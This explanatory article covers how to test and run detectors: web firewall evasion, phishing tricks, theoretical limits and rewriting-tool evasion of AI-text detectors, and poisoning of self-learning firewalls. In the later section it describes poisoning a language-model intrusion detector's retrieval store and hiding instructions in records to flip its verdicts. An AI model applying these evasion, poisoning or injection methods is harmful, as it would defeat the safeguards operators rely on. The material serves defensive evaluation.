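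*WAPP* (2026) includes a test of a web firewall, a program that inspects requests to a website and blocks malicious ones. At the recommended setting, a widely used set of rules blocked all five standard attacks but let through five of eleven variants, so the perfect score on standard attacks was a poor guide to how the rules would handle variants. The rules blocked all five variants aimed at databases but none of the three that tried to run scripts in a visitor's browser. The researchers picked variants that they thought might work, so five in eleven isn't the failure rate on real traffic.

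### What real phishing pages did

Many laboratory attacks use an algorithm to search for the change that lowers a detector's score most. If the attacker has the model, the algorithm can follow the gradient; otherwise it can send many queries and learn from the answers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that this research had lost touch with practice. Thousands of papers had shown that models were vulnerable, yet the people who run such systems remained sceptical.

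One of their three case studies was the phishing investigation mentioned at the start, in which criminals disguised their pages with simple changes to images. The criminals had little reason to use an optimisation algorithm if blurring a logo was enough. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023) describes a talk in which two of the researchers presented 11 tactics that phishers use.

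The researchers looked only at pages the detector classified with low confidence, so they could have missed optimised attacks. A successful one might lead the detector to classify a harmful page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the sample. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work and that criminals use them, but weaker evidence that criminals use nothing else.

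A company should therefore first test the tricks that take little effort. Optimised attacks are also useful for estimating what a more determined attacker could do, provided the altered page would still deceive a person.

### A limit on detecting machine-written text

The publishing company may also want to know whether a person wrote an article. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do this. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine text M and human text H:

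TV(M, H) = max over E of |P(a text from M is in E) − P(a text from H is in E)|

Here E is any set of texts, such as all those that contain a certain phrase. TV is the largest difference, over all such sets, between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts in the set. If 30% of machine texts and 10% of human texts contain the phrase, TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

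A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest possible detection rate against every false positive rate and taking the area under the curve gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC (called AUC in the tests of backdoor scanners) is here the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one. When TV is 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At the same TV and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could catch at most 21% of machine-written texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

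The formula is not in dispute, but Sadasivan and colleagues also assumed that TV will shrink as models improve, and their evidence for this is limited. They measured TV on toy data and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the GPT-2 calculation possible, they merged the vocabulary into five groups of tokens, which can hide differences between human and machine text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. If an account has posted hundreds of messages, small differences add up, and the TV between a human-written collection and a machine-written one approaches 1. The number of independent samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so a TV of 0.1 requires about four times as many as a TV of 0.2. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from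 the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Longer texts also improved detection, even after paraphrasing, although paraphrasing still lowered performance by about 15%.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) agrees that ignoring the length and number of texts makes the original result too pessimistic. But the reply doesn't help when the company has only one short article from a new writer. It also assumes that every sample has the same origin, whereas a writer may use a model for only some articles.

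Checking more text improves a detector's accuracy less if it makes the same mistake throughout. In 2026, NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers (18.4% of submissions) for substantial AI use, based on how many passages in each paper a commercial detector had flagged. Saha, Juneja and colleagues had found that the detector misjudged about 3% of short reviews that people wrote and a model polished (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). If its errors were independent from passage to passage, it would almost never flag more than half the passages in a paper that a model had only polished. But an author whose natural style resembles a model's might trigger errors in passage after passage.

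### Detection rates after rewriting

For unaltered machine text, TV still seems to be high. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 98.3% of fully machine-written reviews and flagged none of the human ones. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, so TV must have been about 0.98 or more for these reviews. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, and Pangram may have seen some in training, which would inflate its result.

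People who want to hide their use of a model can have software rewrite the text. Saha and colleagues tested this on reviews. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested it on abstracts of research papers, and Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested it on passages from US government agencies. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested ordinary paraphrasing, which isn't designed to evade detection, on texts from eight fields. The table gives some of their results.

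| Study | Detector | False positive rate | Machine text caught before rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 100% | 44.6% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPTZero | 1% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 abstracts | Pangram | 0% | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 55.8% | 4.0% |
| Shill and Nandi | Binoculars | 1% | 74% | 68% |
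| Shill and Nandi | Lastde | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | Jev, a general-purpose model | 5% | 73% | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | 5% | 8% | 20% |

GPTZero caught 86.7% of rewritten text in one study and 4.0% in another, although both used the same commercial rewriting service. The abstracts in one study were shorter than the reviews in the other, and the GPTZero versions may also have differed, but neither study can show which difference mattered. A company therefore can't assume that a published detection rate will apply to its own articles.

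GPTZero's high rate on rewritten reviews also came with many false positives. It labelled 65.6% of reviewers' own work as AI when that work had been polished by a model and then put through the rewriting service. It seems to have been responding to the rewriting more than to who wrote the review.

The government passages were hard to classify even before they were rewritten to evade detection. The machine versions were already model rewrites of human originals. With false positives limited to 5%, four of the five detectors caught only 4% to 8% of these machine versions, about as many as random flagging would catch. Jev did much better, but Wang and colleagues set the threshold for that limit using the same human texts they tested it on. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

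Rewriting text to evade a detector can leave other clues. Wang and colleagues checked the output of 11 commercial rewriting tools for altered numbers, names and quoted phrases. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrases, but even with quotations excluded, ten of the tools changed a number or name in at least 20% of documents. Editors who check facts may therefore catch a rewritten article whatever score the detector gives it.

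Honest writers use models too, and whether flagging their work is an error depends on the publisher's rules. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, set five detectors to a false positive rate of 1%. The best two caught 91% and 94% of text that a model had written directly, and flagged 31% and 15% of human text that a model had rewritten. Under a ban on all use of models, those flags are correct, but the detectors miss most of the rewritten text. If the publisher allows help with wording, the same flags are false accusations.

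Karr and colleagues found higher rates for abstracts that a model had revised. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of them, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80%. They conclude that honest editing now carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their instructions asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. When Saha and colleagues told the model to preserve the content, the same detectors labelled only about 3% of the results as AI. Even a 3% false positive rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations across 75,000 reviews, roughly the number at NeurIPS in 2025. A rate of 0.1% would mean 75.

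### Detectors that learn from what they see

Because attackers change their methods, many detectors keep learning from recent traffic. An attack that evades the detector today may enter its training data as an example of normal behaviour, poisoning that data and making the next attack easier.

The firewall in *WAPP* learns what visitors normally type into each field of a website and blocks everything else. To test it, the researchers added malicious requests to 990 ordinary ones, assuming that an existing firewall had already let them through. These are the results for a username field with the system's protections switched off.

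| Poisoned share of traffic | Malicious requests, approximately | Later attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

The firewall blocked none of the 15 legitimate usernames in the test, so no user complaints would have alerted its owner to a problem.

With its protections on, the firewall let no attacks through, even when 10% of the traffic was poisoned. But it blocked 12 of the 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate entry in a free-text comment field. The main cause was a rule that allowed a punctuation mark only if it appeared in at least 90% of past entries. Commas appeared in 47% of legitimate comments, so the firewall rejected any comment with a comma.

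With the limit lowered to 10%, the firewall accepted all 43 usernames in a more representative sample and still blocked all 13 attacks. But the lower limit may make the firewall easier to poison. In a separate test, a simulated attacker spread requests across 60 internet addresses and more than 12 hours, and got a forbidden character into as many as half the entries for a field. The 90% limit stopped this attack, but *WAPP* reports no test of the 10% limit against it.

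A detector can also learn without retraining. The intrusion detector built by Apurba and colleagues retrieves labelled records of similar traffic from a store and gives them to a language model, which classifies the new traffic. An attacker who can add to the store, perhaps through a shared feed of threat reports, can insert attack records labelled as harmless. These records affect the next lookup, but deleting them removes their influence, which is much harder to do with a trained model.

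The main defence compares each record with the average record of every class. If a record labelled "harmless" looks more like an attack, the system moves it down the search results. On a scale where 1 means performance returned to its level without an attack, the combined defences scored 1.0 when 1% of the store was poisoned and 0.57 when 30% was. Even full recovery left a weak detector, because the lookup system scored only 0.27 without an attack, on a measure that counts every class equally. An ordinary classifier scored 0.68 on the same 499 records, also without an attack.

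Retrieving several records for each decision also helped. By hiding instructions to the language model in a record, the attacker changed the verdict in 35% to 55% of cases when the system retrieved one record, but in only 0.6% to 2.4% when it retrieved several.

### Testing and running a detector

The company should have someone try to get spam past its screener before spammers do. The tester should see the same verdicts a writer would and be able to revise and resubmit. An editor should then check that each altered item still works as spam. The company should report the detection rate after one attempt, after ten attempts and so on. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, a spammer with ten attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one item through, and one who learned from each rejection could do better.

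Anyone who tests a detector on altered machine text should alter genuine submissions in the same way, since formatting and grammar software also changes honest writers' text. Shill and Nandi did this with an alteration that readers can't see. When they altered only the machine text, one detector's AUROC seemed to improve from 0.75 to almost 1. When they altered the human text too, the AUROC was 0.58, and the detector flagged 98% of the human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Cleaning up the text before scoring it brought that rate back to 1%, but cleaning can't undo changes to the wording.

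The company should choose its false positive limit first, then compare detection rates at that limit. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. After paraphrasing, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 while its detection rate at a 1% limit fell from 74% to 68%. To set the threshold, the editors can score recent genuine submissions, find the score that only 1% of them exceed, and check it on a separate set. This takes many submissions. Karr and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 306 old abstracts, but a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would also flag none about one time in five.

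The editors should also check the rate for different subjects and lengths. Pangram flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of those authors may have used a model, so the difference may not be due to errors, but it is large enough to investigate. The rate can also be higher for short texts. One of Shill and Nandi's detectors flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

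New submissions shouldn't go straight into the training data. The company can hold them back until editors have checked their labels, which also gives readers time to report spam that got through. It shouldn't use the screener's own verdicts as labels, because any spam the screener missed would then count as genuine. *WAPP* waits until a pattern has appeared for at least 12 hours, in at least 50 requests from at least 50 addresses. It then runs each new rule without enforcing it, to see what it would block. This step matters because one rule with plenty of supporting evidence would have blocked 28 of 43 legitimate usernames. Waiting means the screener takes longer to learn about new kinds of spam, so editors may have to block those by hand in the meantime.

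Finally, writers need a way to appeal. In the example at the start, more than half of the flagged submissions were genuine even before anyone tried to evade the screener. An editor who hasn't seen the score should reread the article. If the dispute is about machine writing, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision history and the author's own explanation, and never treating a detector's score as sufficient evidence of misconduct. The company can use successful appeals to find errors, but it can't calculate the false positive rate from them, because many honest writers won't bother to appeal. Spammers can also appeal, so an editor should check each case before it enters the training data.
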